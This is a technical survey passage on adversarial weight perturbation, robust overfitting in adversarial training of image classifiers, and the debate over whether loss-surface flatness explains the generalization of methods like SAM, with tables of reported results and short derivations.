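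1. Hold the weights at $w$ and attack every image in the batch with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).
2. Hold the attacked images fixed, and compute the gradient $g_l$ of their average loss with respect to each layer's weights. Move each layer along its own gradient, by at most $\gamma$ times the size of its weights: $v_l = \gamma \|w_l\| \, g_l / \|g_l\|$.
3. Compute the gradient of the same loss at the perturbed weights $w + v$.
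4. Take the ordinary descent step with this gradient, and subtract $v$, so that the update starts from the original weights: $w \leftarrow (w + v) - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(w+v) - v$.

Steps 2 to 4 are nearly the same as the update in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), applied to attacked images. The main difference is that SAM uses one radius for the whole network, so a layer with a small gradient hardly moves. AWP rescales each layer's gradient separately, so every layer moves by the same fraction of its weight norm. With $\gamma = 0.005$, a layer with weight norm 20 moves by 0.1, and one with norm 2 moves by 0.01.

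The layer-relative bound also means that rescaling ReLU layers doesn't affect AWP. If one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, their perturbations change in the same proportion, so the perturbed network computes the same function as it did before the rescaling.

AWP adds only about 8% to training time, whereas SAM roughly doubles it. Both methods need one extra gradient computation per update, but adversarial training with a ten-step attack already needs eleven, so a twelfth makes little difference. Wu and colleagues found that using five or ten steps for the weight perturbation gave almost the same robustness as using one. Alternating several times between attacking the images and attacking the weights brought small gains but took much more computation.

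### How much robustness does AWP add?

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs with and without AWP and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack. The table gives the highest test robustness reached during training and the test robustness after the last epoch.

| Dataset and type of limit | AT, best | AT, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
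| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, per pixel | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, length | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, length | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% |
| SVHN, length | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |

On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, AWP reduced the fall in robustness from 8.4 points to 0.7. It was less successful on SVHN, where robustness still fell by 3.3 points with the per-pixel limit. With the length limit, robustness on SVHN fell more with AWP (4.8 points) than without it (1.8), but the final network trained with AWP was still more robust than the one trained without it.

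On CIFAR-10, AWP leads plain AT by 10.3 points after the last epoch. A sensible developer would have stopped plain AT early, though, and AWP's lead over the best AT checkpoint is 2.6 points. That is still better than weight penalties and image augmentations, none of which beat early stopping when Wu and colleagues tested them in the same setting.

Because a gain under PGD may not hold against a better attack, Wu and colleagues also tested with AutoAttack. It combines three attacks that use the network's gradients with one that uses only its outputs, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, AWP raised robustness from 52.6% to 54.0% with plain AT and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. These networks topped the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time. When added to a method that already trained on 500,000 extra images, AWP raised robustness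 by only 0.5 points (59.5% to 60.1%) and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 points.

The benefit depends on the radius $\gamma$ of the weight perturbation. Values between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well in these tests. At 0.02, training and test robustness were closest together, but both had fallen.

### Random noise in the weights

Perturbing the weights at random is simpler than attacking them because it needs no extra gradient. It also seems consistent with the theory behind AWP. Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a bound on test error under attack, and the bound contains the average rise in loss under random weight noise. They minimize the worst-case rise instead because it is at least as large as the average.

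In their experiments, however, random noise did not work. On a network trained with plain AT, an adversarial perturbation with $\gamma = 0.005$ raised the loss sharply, whereas random noise had an obvious effect only at $\gamma = 1$, when it was as large as the weights. Training with random noise up to $\gamma = 0.3$ changed neither the loss surface nor the test robustness much. From $\gamma = 0.6$, the noise flattened the surface but was too strong for the network to learn properly, and test robustness fell.

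The radii differ so much because the two kinds of perturbation affect the loss at different orders. To first order, AWP adds $\gamma \sum_l \|w_l\| \|g_l\|$ to the loss, by the same argument that gives SAM its penalty on the gradient's length. The first-order effects of random noise in the weights cancel on average, leaving a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \, \mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each weight and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the loss's curvatures. This term is tiny unless the noise is large.

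Random noise can still help if the trainer uses it differently. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) builds on TRADES, which compares the predictions on clean and attacked images. It adds terms that compare how those two predictions would respond to small random changes in the weights. The first-order effects no longer cancel because the method compares the responses before averaging over the random changes.

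With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the weights raised robustness under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 54.2% for TRADES alone and from 56.2% to 57.4% for TRADES with AWP. Accuracy on clean images rose by about a point in both cases. The full version of the method took 42% longer per epoch than TRADES and used twice the memory. Jin and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results measure peak robustness and do not show whether random noise prevents the later decline. They do show that weight perturbation can improve robustness beyond what AWP achieves.

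### Which examples should the weight adversary target?

AWP raises the average loss of the whole batch, but only some of the examples seem to matter. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, first varied the size of the perturbation on CIFAR-10. Small perturbations raised peak robustness somewhat, and large ones lowered it a lot. They concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that resistance to weight changes does not in itself make a network more robust to adversarial images. They argue that withstanding large weight changes leaves a network less capacity to withstand input attacks.

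They then sorted the attacked training images by loss and perturbed the weights to raise the loss on one group at a time. Using only low-loss images, which the network already classifies well despite the attack, eliminated robust overfitting. Using only high-loss images did not prevent it and also made the network less robust.

The modified method therefore uses a loss threshold, set at 1.7 for CIFAR-10. An attacked image has a loss below 1.7 when the network gives the correct class a probability above 18%, compared with 10% for guessing evenly among the ten classes. The method perturbs the weights to raise the loss of images below the threshold and ignores the others. It takes at most ten steps, stopping sooner if no image is left below the threshold. Early in training, nearly every attacked image is above it, so the method hardly perturbs the weights.

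On a PreAct ResNet-18, this modification raised peak robustness under PGD from 55.5% with ordinary AWP to 58.6%, and last-epoch robustness from 54.6% to 58.0%. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was only about 0.2 points. With plain AT on WideResNet-34-10, the modified method beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which maximizes a different loss, so much of the extra gain is probably specific to PGD.

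The cross-entropy loss suggests why ordinary AWP is inefficient. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score has size $1 - p$. An image with $p = 0.2$ therefore influences the shared perturbation about eight times as strongly as one with $p = 0.9$. Without a threshold, hard images have an outsized influence on the perturbation's direction. Yu and colleagues found weight perturbation useless or harmful for these images.

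### Rival explanations of robust overfitting

A second paper from the same group, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022), examines whether these low-loss images cause robust overfitting. The group noticed that robust overfitting does not occur when the input attack is weak. Most training images have a low loss under a weak attack, whereas the losses are spread widely under a strong one. The researchers therefore removed images from training according to their loss. Removing low-loss images from the start eliminated robust overfitting, but removing high-loss images at epoch 100 did not.

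Most of the damage came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network grows more robust, the attack on these images becomes too weak for it to learn anything from them, and fitting them further only does harm. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' observation that the decline starts soon after the first reduction in the learning rate.

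Dong and colleagues had earlier proposed nearly the opposite, that high-loss images cause robust overfitting because the network memorizes them. The two accounts may partly describe the same images at different times, because a hard image becomes a low-loss one once the network memorizes it. But if memorizing hard images were the whole cause, removing them at epoch 100 should have helped more than it did.

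Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, instead focus on the features that the network stops using. Some features are shared by several classes. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes of CIFAR-10. But the training label for a car gives all the probability to "car", so a network that relies on wheels also raises the score of "truck", which adds a small amount to the loss. While the loss is high, using wheels still reduces it overall. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by replacing shared features with ones specific to a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof. The network then has fewer features to rely on when classifying new images under attack.

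To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each pair of classes relied on the same features under attack. The overlap increased until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk considerably by epoch 200. It hardly shrank when a second network supplied labels that gave some probability to related classes. This training method also overfits much less. The evidence for real images is mostly correlational, although a simplified mathematical model supports the mechanism.

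AWP's success fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't favor one over the others. In each, the harm comes from driving the loss on attacked training images very low, whether the network does so by memorizing individual images or by discarding useful features. AWP makes so low a loss hard to reach because the network has to fit the images with perturbed weights. Flatness in general explains less, since perturbing the weights to raise the loss on high-loss images did not stop the overfitting.

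Preventing the decline is also not enough to make a network robust. Yu and colleagues tried a cruder way to stop networks from overfitting to low-loss images, scaling each such image's loss up to a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10 this almost eliminated the decline under PGD, with accuracy peaking at 56.90% and ending at 56.87%. But the same network's best accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for plain AT. The gap between the two attacks was even wider for a larger network on SVHN, which scored 79.0% under PGD and 34.7% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a weakness against attacks that rescale the network's output scores. Using weight perturbation for the same purpose did make the CIFAR-10 network more robust, and its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 50.7% and ended at 50.3%.

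Another explanation is a shortage of data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple mathematical models. A data shortage would explain why extra images were the one remedy that worked for Rice and colleagues, and why AWP added so little to a method that already used extra images. This explanation is compatible with the others, because a network with more images to fit has less opportunity to memorize each one. *Does Order Matter* also lists newer theories based on training stability and the complexity of the network's representations.

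### Generated images and the state of robust training in 2026

Generated images have been the most effective remedy so far. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to produce up to 50 million new images in the style of CIFAR-10. The diffusion model had learned only from the original 50,000 training images. They trained classifiers on a mixture of original and generated images using TRADES and weight averaging, which takes a running average of the weights during training as the final network's weights.

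They report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting. They also raised peak robustness by much more than AWP had. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with the limit of 8 per pixel value, as Wang and colleagues list them:

| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP, no generated images | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | no generated images | 57.1% | 85.3% |
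| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 63.4% | 91.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated images | 67.3% | 92.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.7% | 93.3% |

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs with generated images lasted 400 to 2,400 epochs, while those without lasted 200. Without new images, though, longer training causes robust overfitting. An epoch here still means 50,000 images, of which 35,000 are generated in the run with 1 million generated images. Over that run's 400 epochs, the network sees each generated image about 14 times and each original about 120 times. In a 200-epoch run without generated images, it sees each original 200 times. The network trained with generated images therefore has less opportunity to memorize any single image.

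Leading results in 2026 still built on this recipe. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call it arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting to date. They add a term that pulls the classifier's activations on attacked images towards those of the diffusion model. With 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, this raised robustness on CIFAR-10 from 71.3% to 72.0%, with 95.1% accuracy on clean images. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues used AWP in training.

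Both recipes still use weight averaging, but it does not explain the size of the gains. Wang and colleagues used the same averaging throughout, and robustness kept rising as they added images and training time. Huang and colleagues trained the same ImageNet networks with and without 4 million generated images, allowing attacks to change each pixel value by at most 4. The added images raised robustness from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. Research groups can compare results like these largely because of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and invites outside attacks where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness.

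Robust overfitting is still a problem for developers who train without such data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of AT that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. AWP lengthens an ordinary 200-epoch run by about 8%, whereas the generated-data recipe needs a good diffusion model for the type of image and, for its best results, around 2,000 epochs. Huang and colleagues report two minutes per epoch for CIFAR on four H100 processors, and at that rate 2,000 epochs take almost three days.

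## Is flatness the reason these methods generalize better?

Flatness probably explains some but not all of the benefit of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Within adversarial training (AT), flatter networks usually overfit less. But across ordinary networks trained in different ways, flatness predicts test accuracy poorly. Researchers have also constructed networks that are as flat as possible and still fail on new data.

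SAM does flatten the loss. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and estimated that the training loss's largest curvature in any direction at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. Researchers disagree about whether this flatness causes the better test results or only accompanies them.

### The theoretical argument and its weak step

Suppose that adding a lot of random noise to a network's weights hardly raises its training loss. A few digits of precision per weight are then enough to describe the network, which leaves little room for memorized training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn this idea into a guarantee. In the proof behind SAM, the noise $u$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $k$ weights, and with high probability

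$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(w+u)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(w+u)\big] + C$$

Here $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the loss on the whole population and $L$ the training loss. The term $C$ shrinks with more training examples and grows with the size of the weights relative to the noise. Both losses in this bound are averages over random directions. The worst case enters only when Foret and colleagues convert the bound into the one that motivates SAM:

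1. They assume that noise does not lower the population loss, so the left side is at least $L_{\mathcal{D}}(w)$.
2. They choose $\sigma$ so that the noise vector is almost always shorter than $\rho$.
3. They replace the average training loss under noise with the highest training loss within radius $\rho$, adding a small allowance for the rare longer vectors.

The third step is valid because a maximum is at least as large as an average, but the maximum can be far larger. At a minimum of the loss, random noise of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ times the average curvature, while the worst perturbation of the same length raises it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ times the largest curvature. If a network has a million weights and the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.001 in all the others, the average curvature is about 0.0011, so the worst-case rise is about 90,000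 times the average rise.

The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer SAM to training with random noise, which would directly lower the tighter version of the bound. In experiments, however, adversarial perturbations improve generalization much more than random ones, so the advantage of using the worst direction must come from something the theorem leaves out.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, object that the bound holds only for average directions, not for the uphill direction SAM uses. A version of the bound with the true maximum also holds, but SAM's single uphill step only approximates that maximum. The approximation can be poor. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues estimated the largest rise in loss at 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five.

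*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* justifies AWP by taking the same step from average to worst-case perturbations. Wu and colleagues also scale the noise to the length of the trained weights, which makes the complexity term a constant. But a PAC-Bayes bound requires a reference distribution chosen before the data are seen, and here its width depends on the trained weights. Foret and colleagues avoid this by fixing a list of possible widths in advance and adding a small penalty to the bound for choosing among them.

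The constant is also very large at the radii that AWP uses. For a network with 11 million weights, 50,000 training images and noise about as long as AWP's perturbation ($\gamma = 0.005$), the complexity term is several thousand, so the bound rules nothing out.

### Flatness and robustness under attack

The experimental evidence for flatness is stronger, especially in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues moved a network's weights along random directions and plotted the loss on attacked images, generating new attacks at every point. Earlier studies, which had found no clear link between flatness and robustness, reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss elsewhere.

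In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the loss surface stayed flat until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 103. It then became sharper as the robust generalization gap widened. The same pattern appeared with other networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules. Several improved versions of adversarial training (AT) also had flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than plain AT, although none of them perturbs the weights.

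The early-stopped network had the flattest loss surface and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but its test robustness was not the highest because its training robustness was still low. A network's loss surface can be flat because the network has not learned much yet.

These plots also show random directions, although AWP perturbs the worst one. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured both. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w)$ for the loss at weights $w$ after an attack on the inputs. Their two measures are

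$$\text{average case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w+v)\big] - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w)$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \max_{v}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w+v) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w)$$

In both the average case and the worst case, the perturbation $v_l$ of each layer can be at most a fraction $\xi$ of the size of that layer's weights. The attack on the inputs starts over for the perturbed network. Because random directions do so little damage, $\xi$ was 0.5 for the average case and 0.00075, nearly 700 times smaller, for the worst case.

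They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of AT. The table gives some of the results at the end of training, with test error measured under AutoAttack. A lower flatness measure means a flatter network.

| Training method | Robust test error | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (stronger image distortions) | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
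| AWP | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Random label noise | 56.2% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Entropy-SGD (an older flatness method) | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU units in place of ReLU | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Plain AT | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the networks Stutz and colleagues studied, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, compared with 0.54 for worst-case flatness. This fits poorly with the theory behind AWP, which targets worst-case flatness. They caution that the worst-case measure depends more on the chosen radius, so it is harder to compare between methods.

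The evidence on whether AWP finds flatter solutions is conflicting. In plots of the loss along adversarial weight directions, the AWP network looked particularly sharp, yet its worst-case sharpness was less than half that of a network trained with plain adversarial training. The paper reporting these results concludes that plots are an unreliable way to judge flatness, partly because networks differ in the height of the loss as well as its slope.

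The correlation is also weaker evidence about robustness than it first appears. With ten classes, giving each class equal probability produces a loss of about 2.3, and overfitted networks often have a higher loss than that on attacked images. Lowering the loss from 4 to 3 mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting many of them. Flatness also seems to track the decline in robustness late in training better than the peak before it. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by final error, averaging 54.3%, 58.7% and 61.0%, and the less robust groups were sharper by both measures. With early stopping, the errors were 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the sharpest group had a lower error than the middle one.

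*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested at large scale whether flatness and other measures still track robust generalization when the training setting varies. The other measures included the margin, which is roughly the distance from an example to a wrong answer, and the smoothness of the network's output. Both often had strong negative correlations with the robust gap. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites these results as evidence that reliable measures are hard to find, and interprets the correlations to mean that pushing margin or smoothness past some threshold can make robust generalization worse.

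### Rescaling a network changes its sharpness

The best-known objection to flatness as an explanation for generalization is theoretical. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that one can make a ReLU network almost arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its outputs.

The smallest case has one weight in each of two layers, so the network computes $f(x) = w_2 \, \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$. Let the only training example be $x = 1$ with target 1, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(1) - 1)^2$. The weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ fit the example exactly, and so do $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, which give the same function.

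At a perfect fit, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) depends only on how the output responds to the two weights:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{(1,1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{(10,\,0.1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest curvature is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. An adversary that can move the weights a distance of 0.05 can raise the loss to 0.0026 in the first network and 0.125 in the second. The sum of the curvatures, which determines the effect of random noise, also rises from 2 to 100.01. Both worst-case and average-case sharpness are therefore about fifty times higher in the second network, although the two networks have exactly the same test performance.

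Rescaling the weights also changes the curvature of real networks. The largest curvature of Stutz and colleagues' plain AT network was 1,990. Scaling the weights up reduced it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither affected robustness. Dinh and colleagues also considered an older definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so it can't be used to distinguish good minima from bad ones.

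Defenders of flatness can answer the rescaling argument by measuring perturbations relative to the size of the weights. If each weight in the example may change by up to 5%, the largest output is $1.05 \times 1.05 = 1.1025$ for the first network and $10.5 \times 0.105 = 1.1025$ for the second. Stutz and colleagues give this answer, and AWP's radius, which is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, is also unaffected by the rescaling. The rescaling argument therefore counts against some measures of flatness, including those with a fixed radius like SAM's, but does not show that flatness is irrelevant.

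### Does flatness predict the accuracy of ordinary networks?

Experiments have to settle whether a sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling the weights predicts generalization. Supporters could point to a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, which compared more than 40 proposed predictors of generalization on small image networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) notes that sharpness measures performed best in that study, and treats the counterexamples as pathological cases that rarely arise in practice.

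*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) disputes the method behind that ranking, because a measure can do well on average over many training settings and still fail badly in some of them. In the paper's 1.6 million comparisons, which covered 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, no measure ranked networks correctly across all the settings.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on larger networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They scaled each weight's allowed perturbation to that weight's size, which removes the rescaling problem. For some measurements they also normalized the output scores. Without this, a classifier that already gets every training example right can reduce its sharpness just by becoming more confident. Singh and colleagues found the same shortcut in language models.

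They separated the strong claim that sharpness and test error rise together from the weak claim that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. They compared networks of the same architecture trained on the same data, using a rank correlation that is 1 if, in every pair, the sharper network has the higher test error, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is always reversed.

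- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, sharpness did not identify the best networks on ImageNet. On shifted test sets such as sketches, flatter networks consistently did worse.
- For 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one test set their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

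These networks had not all reached near-zero training error, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Neither claim held up even in this smaller setting. Sharpness tracked test error well among ResNets trained with the same image augmentation, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers, one version gave a correlation of −0.68.

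The learning rate explains some of these reversals. Larger learning rates tend to produce flatter networks, so flatness partly reflects how a network was trained. Training a ResNet from scratch with a large learning rate often improves generalization, so flatness and accuracy rise together. But fine-tuning CLIP with a large learning rate damages features that CLIP learned from a much bigger dataset, so the resulting network is flatter but less accurate on unfamiliar images.

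The right measure of flatness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ have lower average-case sharpness than $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, at 1 versus 2, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 1 versus 0.5. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter in the true relationship, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter a little.

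All this is evidence against using flatness to rank networks that differ in many ways. It is weaker evidence on whether adding SAM to a fixed training recipe improves generalization by making the network flatter. The ResNet results suggest that flatness can reflect a real effect within one recipe even if it fails as a measure across recipes.

Later work has not settled the question. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure of how evenly curvature is spread over directions and, in contrast to the 2023 results, reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. Rescaling a layer multiplies all the curvatures within it by the same factor, so a measure of their relative sizes can stay the same. The paper acknowledges that measures unaffected by rescaling can still differ in how well they correlate with generalization.

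*Position* (2025) takes the opposite side, arguing that many generalization measures are fragile. Small changes to the optimizer, the settings or the stopping point usually leave a network's test accuracy about the same, so a measure that captured the cause of good generalization should be similarly stable, but many are not. A bound based on the functions a network can represent was stable but too insensitive to reflect how training affects generalization. For developers choosing between finished networks, held-out test data is more useful than any of these measures.

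### Equally flat networks can succeed or fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest networks always generalize. Flatness here means a low sum of curvatures, which is the average-case kind. They used a task simple enough for proofs, in which each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained small two-layer networks on 100 examples, using SAM with one example per batch.

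| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added before the ReLU that lets a unit stay off unless its input is close to one particular pattern. A network with biases can therefore have one unit for each training example and output zero for every other input. Such a network classifies the 100 training examples correctly and fails on the other billion or so possible inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that no network that fits the data exactly is flatter. They also construct an equally flat network with four active units that classifies every input correctly.

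For a perfectly fitted network, the sum of curvatures depends only on how sensitive the outputs on the training examples are to the weights. Both networks reach the lowest possible sum by using a single, well-balanced unit for each example. Flatness on the training set doesn't measure whether that unit also works on new inputs.

With bias terms, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but SAM's solution generalized much worse, and its test performance started to decline after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations to a fixed length, flat memorizing solutions also exist, but SAM reached almost perfect test accuracy. Flatness cannot distinguish the good solutions from the bad ones here, so something else about the training process must have led SAM to a good one.

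These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and a practical network may have no memorizing solution as flat as the one that generalizes best. But the results rule out any general theory in which flatness alone guarantees good generalization.

### An explanation based on what the network learns

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that SAM generalizes better because it keeps the network from memorizing noise early in training. In their model, each input has several patches, like pieces of an image. One patch contains a signal that indicates the class, and the others contain random noise. Some training labels are wrong. A small convolutional network can fit the data by learning the signal or by memorizing the noise in each example.

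SAM affects the memorization in three steps.

1. A ReLU unit that supports an example's training label starts to respond to that example's noise. Ordinary SGD would strengthen the response.
2. SAM first perturbs the weights to raise the loss, which weakens the response. Noise vectors in many dimensions are long, so the perturbation is enough to push the unit's response below zero and switch it off.
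3. A unit that is off has zero gradient. When SAM computes its update at the perturbed weights, the unit learns nothing from that noise, while the network continues to learn the signal.

Chen and colleagues prove that this makes a large difference to how strong the signal must be. With the number of examples and patches and the noise level held fixed, SGD needs a signal whose strength grows with the fourth root of the dimension $d$. Below that threshold, its test error stays at least 10 percentage points above the unavoidable error from wrong labels. SAM needs a signal of constant strength, up to logarithmic factors. For example, raising the dimension from 1,000 to 16,000 doubles the signal strength SGD needs but hardly changes what SAM needs. Their simulations, with 20 training examples and up to 20,000 dimensions, agree with the theory.

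This account fits two facts that the PAC-Bayes argument does not explain. The first is that random perturbations help less than adversarial ones. A random perturbation in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with the noise in any particular example, so it would seldom switch off the right units. The second is that SAM's largest reported gains are on mislabelled data, where a network can fit the wrong labels only by memorizing them.

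The proof concerns a network that starts with SAM and finishes with SGD, so the benefit there comes from the early phase. Mastromichalakis found that on real images, SAM works just as well when training starts with SGD and switches to SAM partway through, so preventing early memorization can't be the whole explanation either.

The two explanations can also overlap, because searching for flatness can lead a network to learn the right features. In Wen and colleagues' network with batch normalization, SAM concentrated the first layer's weights on the two inputs that determine the label. The weights attached to each of these inputs had a norm of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input. Wen and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently varied training set, all the flattest solutions for this network concentrate their weights on the relevant inputs.

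## When is a weight perturbation equivalent to an activation perturbation?

When one example passes through one fully connected layer, perturbing the weights is exactly equivalent to perturbing the activations. Every bounded change to the weights shifts the layer's output by a bounded amount, and every shift within that bound results from some weight change. The equivalence fails when several examples, or several positions within one example, share a weight change. It therefore applies to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) with a separate perturbation for each example, but not to the usual version with one perturbation per batch.

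### One example and one layer

A fully connected layer multiplies its incoming activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z = Wh$. Suppose an adversary adds a matrix $V$ to the weights, with $\|V\|_F \le \rho$. The Frobenius norm $\|V\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of $V$ with its entries written as one long vector, which is the length that SAM limits. The output becomes $Wh + Vh$, so the weight change shifts the layer's output activations by $d = Vh$.

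The shifts that the adversary can produce are exactly the vectors of length at most $\rho\|h\|$. The proof has two halves.

1. No weight change exceeds this limit. Each entry of $Vh$ is the product of a row of $V$ with $h$, and its size is at most the length of the row times $\|h\|$. Squaring these and adding over the rows gives $\|Vh\| \le \|V\|_F\|h\| \le \rho\|h\|$.
2. The adversary can reach every shift within the limit. For a desired shift $d$, choose

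$$V = \frac{d\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Vh = d\,\frac{h^\top h}{\|h\|^2} = d, \qquad \|V\|_F = \frac{\|d\|}{\|h\|} \le \rho$$

This matrix has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of $h$. For example, suppose a layer has a single output and $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. To raise the output by 1, the adversary adds $(0.12, 0.16)$ to the weights, a change of length $0.2$.

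Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that this weight change is the smallest one that produces the same shift, and the only one of that size. They also show that it leaves the layer's response unchanged for any input orthogonal to $h$. The equivalence fails only when $h = 0$, because then no weight change has any effect.

For a single example, the highest loss within radius $\rho$ of this layer's weights is therefore the highest loss within radius $\rho\|h\|$ of its output. The one-step attacks are also equivalent. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the rank-one matrix $g h^\top$. SAM rescales this matrix to length $\rho$, which shifts $z$ by $\rho\|h\|$ in the direction of $g$, as a one-step attack on the activations would.

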